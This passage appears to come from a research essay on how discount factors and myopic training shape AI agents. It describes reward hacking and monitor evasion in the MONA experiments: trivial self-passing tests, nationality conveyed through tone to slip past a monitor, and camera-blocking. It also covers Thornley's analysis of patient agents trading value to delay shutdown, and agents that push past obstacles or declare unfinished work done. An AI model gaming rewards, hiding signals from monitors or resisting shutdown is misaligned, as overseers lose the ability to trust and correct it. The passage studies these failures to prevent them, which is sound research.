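To check the second reason, they ran Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each move, at γ = 0 and with no copying. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent mostly cooperated. It usually repeated its last move, so it mainly compared mutual cooperation with mutual defection. The agent learned to cooperate only when it was given a made-up memory of defecting twice and began as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

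Rotating the learners among copies of the game mostly removed the effect, because another learner then received the benefit of each agent's cooperation. But agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and the shortest interval. Rotation also failed in a more complicated test, a simulated news service whose recommendations changed its users' interests. There, copying the best predictors made predictions more accurate but changed the users more.

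The experiment shows that behaviour can look far-sighted even when the discount is as steep as possible. An observer who tried to infer γ from the cooperation alone would conclude that it was above 1/2. But the experiment doesn't show that selection produces long-term goals, because a policy consisting of one number can't have such goals.

### Training on one step at a time

Some researchers want to make training short-sighted on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are concerned with reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. Some hacks take several steps, with early actions setting up a reward for later ones. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) removes the incentive by choosing each action according to

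$$\pi(s_i)=\operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\left(r^{I}(s_i,\pi(s_i))+r^{A}(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right)$$

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The formula includes no rewards from later steps, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. The agent can still learn plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

The three experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. An evaluator checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. Over ten runs, ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that its code could pass easily. The model earned a higher measured reward than with MONA, but its programs did worse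 on a separate set of good tests.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time, so the model could earn a higher score by conveying the nationality in the rewrite. A monitor penalized any mention of it. Over five runs, the ordinarily trained model and the MONA model both learned to avoid the penalty almost completely, keeping it below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. But the ordinarily trained model conveyed nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and it scored higher than should have been possible without that information. The MONA model scored about as high as was possible without knowing the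 nationality, and its decisions barely changed when the researchers swapped the nationality.

(In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. It still didn't, which they attribute to a reluctance it had before training. That is a small piece of evidence for the starting model view.)

The third experiment varied the agent's horizon. In a grid world, the agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera could score twice. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera, but those that optimized one step at a time didn't. When the overseer's guidance was poor, however, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all.

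These results show that the training horizon can determine whether an agent invests early for a later reward on the tasks it trains on. They are better evidence of this than the length of maths solutions, because the early action benefits the agent only through the later one. But they don't show what the agents would do on other tasks. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model trained myopically may still act over long periods, just as a model trained to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs. MONA removes a training incentive to plan across steps, but a model that already tended to plan this way might continue to do so.

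MONA also relies on a forecast, which *Non-myopia stories* lists as a route to long-term goals. An agent that learns to predict what its overseer expects to be useful may come to pursue distant consequences. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they want the agent to plan in ways the overseer understands. They found that the forecast has to be independent of what actually happens. When they based approval on how a frozen copy of the loan model responded, the hidden signals returned.

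They also describe a version with a horizon of several steps, which counts rewards within the horizon and ignores later ones. Ordinary undiscounted training has the same structure, with the whole episode as its horizon.

### Patience and shutdown

An agent's patience matters a good deal if someone may want to turn it off. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that pursues goals competently but never tries to prevent or cause its own shutdown. He defines a perfectly patient agent as one that doesn't discount the future. Such an agent cares about the amounts it achieves but not their order, so achieving 1, 0, 3 and 4 over four steps is as good as achieving 0, 3, 4 and 1.

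His example is an agent whose goal is to discover facts. A useful agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. Write ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ for a run in which it discovers nothing, then 101 facts, and then shuts down. The argument has three parts:

1. The agent prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, because it is patient enough to wait for the 101 facts.
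2. It is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, because an extra step that achieves nothing is worth nothing.
3. It therefore prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩.

So the agent would give up 50 facts at the first step to delay its shutdown by one step. An agent that halved the value of everything at each step would still make this trade, because 101 facts would be worth 50.5 to it. A perfectly patient agent would give up as many as 100. Thornley proves more generally that an agent that is patient in a given case will give up something either to prevent shutdown or to bring it about, and that a more patient agent will give up more. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

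Thornley suggests training agents to be impatient by using a reward that shrinks over time. He considers this promising but limited, because less patient agents are generally less useful. The suggestion also assumes that discounting rewards in training would make the agent impatient. His theorem can't establish this, because it starts with an agent that has already been trained and has settled preferences.

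The theorem also doesn't require an agent to care about anything after the episode. An agent that cared only about its current task could have a reason to resist shutdown halfway through, but it would need a goal that extended beyond the task to have a reason to resist a shutdown scheduled for afterward.

### Training agents to be neutral about length

Another proposal for avoiding the conclusion of Thornley's theorem is to drop the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of options, and train agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. In the fact-finding example, such an agent could still prefer ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, because both have two steps before shutdown. But it would have no preference between either of them and the shorter ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so the last part of the argument would fail. The agent would be patient within a run of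 fixed length without preferring longer runs.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train for this with a reward called DReST (discounted reward for same-length trajectories), which discounts repetition rather than delay. They group several short episodes together, and the agent earns less each time it repeats a length within a group. The agent can't tell the episodes apart, so it can't alternate between lengths. According to the paper, the best policy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as possible for whichever length comes up.

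A simplified version shows why. A group has eight episodes and two possible lengths, and each earlier use of a length cuts the reward for that length by 10%. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁷, or about 5.7. An agent that tosses a fair coin each time earns about 6.7 on average, which is the most it can expect without knowing which episode it is in.

Undiscounted training (γ = 1) uses an objective that is neutral about episode length, but it can still produce a policy that prefers some lengths. DReST instead gives a neutral policy a higher score than one that always chooses the same length, so developers don't have to rely on the objective's neutrality carrying over to the policy.

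Simple agents in grid worlds learned to choose lengths at random and to pursue their goals effectively. Thornley and colleagues call this "some initial evidence" that the method could work for advanced agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to deep-learning agents and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the grid-world agents as close to the best possible on both usefulness and neutrality.

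*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that the behaviour carried over to environments the agents hadn't trained in, where those trained with DReST were significantly less likely to accept a loss to influence when they shut down. A disposition about time can therefore generalize, at least in small systems, when the reward is designed to produce it. But this is only weak evidence about undiscounted training, which doesn't reward any particular attitude to time. Being neutral about how long a run lasts is also different from giving late outcomes full weight.

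### Agents that keep going and agents that stop early

Agents doing real work can persist too long or stop too soon. One might keep looking for a way around an obstacle when its user would have wanted it to stop and ask. Another might declare a half-finished job done, a failure that Chen and colleagues list in their survey, or rush to a conclusion as it nears the limit on how much text it can process. The first agent can seem patient and the second impatient, and the way developers trained them can seem to be the cause.

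Neither pattern can be traced to the discount factor. If developers trained both agents at γ = 1, as is usual, the discount can't explain the difference between them. Each pattern also has more direct explanations. An outcome reward reinforces getting around an obstacle whenever that leads to success, and nothing discourages it unless the reward includes a penalty for overstepping. An agent could learn this under a moderate discount too. The persistence may also come from the software around the model.

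An agent that stops early may have misjudged whether the job was done. It may have learned to finish before a length cap because runs that exceeded the cap in training received no reward. Or it may be imitating the many documents in its pretraining data that end with a confident summary. Even a patient agent can sensibly hurry near a limit, since it may deliver nothing if it reaches the limit before finishing.

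The same agent might persist with a failing program and then give up on a long report. This would be hard to explain with a single discount rate but easy to explain with habits specific to each kind of task. To learn more from agents in use, an outsider would need a second copy of an agent that differed only in the training discount, and developers have little reason to release one.

### The comparison that would settle more

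Researchers could make those copies themselves by starting from one model and training each copy on the same tasks at a different value of γ. They could then offer all the copies choices unlike anything in training. Ayoub and colleagues and Ma and colleagues trained such copies but tested them on more maths problems or simulated app tasks, so they measured pace on familiar kinds of work.

The second half needs choices in which waiting brings a larger reward for certain. Suppose a copy can take 1 point now or 1.5 points after 1,000 tokens. If it applied its training discount to the choice, the later reward would be worth the following:

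| Discount factor in training | Present value of 1.5 points after 1,000 tokens | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | Wait |
| 0.9999 | 1.36 | Wait |
| 0.999 | 0.55 | Take 1 point now |

Varying the later reward would show how large it must be before each copy chooses it. The copy with γ = 0.999 should switch to the later reward at about 2.7 points, and the copy with γ = 0.9999 at about 1.1.

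In this test, the model shouldn't have to write the 1,000 tokens itself, because a copy with a habit of brevity might then avoid the wait even if it didn't discount later rewards. The environment could produce the text instead. The order of the options should vary, since it strongly affects some models' choices. The starting model should take the same test, to show which preferences were there before training. Another copy should be trained at γ = 1 with a fixed length limit that makes its solutions as short as those of a discounted copy. If both then refused to wait, the cause would be learned brevity rather than the discount itself.

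The experiment would also need several runs at each setting, since Singh found that similar runs can turn out differently. The copies would probably differ in accuracy too, and a more capable copy might choose better simply because it interprets the question correctly. Researchers could check this by telling each copy what discount rate to use, as Fish and colleagues did, and testing whether it can follow the instruction.

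Outcomes after the episode would need a separate test. Each copy could choose between finishing its current task with full marks and giving up some of them to improve the result of a later task, in a new session with no memory of the first. Training gave that later result zero weight for every copy, whatever the value of γ. If the undiscounted copy still gave up more marks than the others, that would be evidence that patience learned within episodes extends beyond them. If all the copies gave up as many marks as the starting model did, the discount would not explain the sacrifice.
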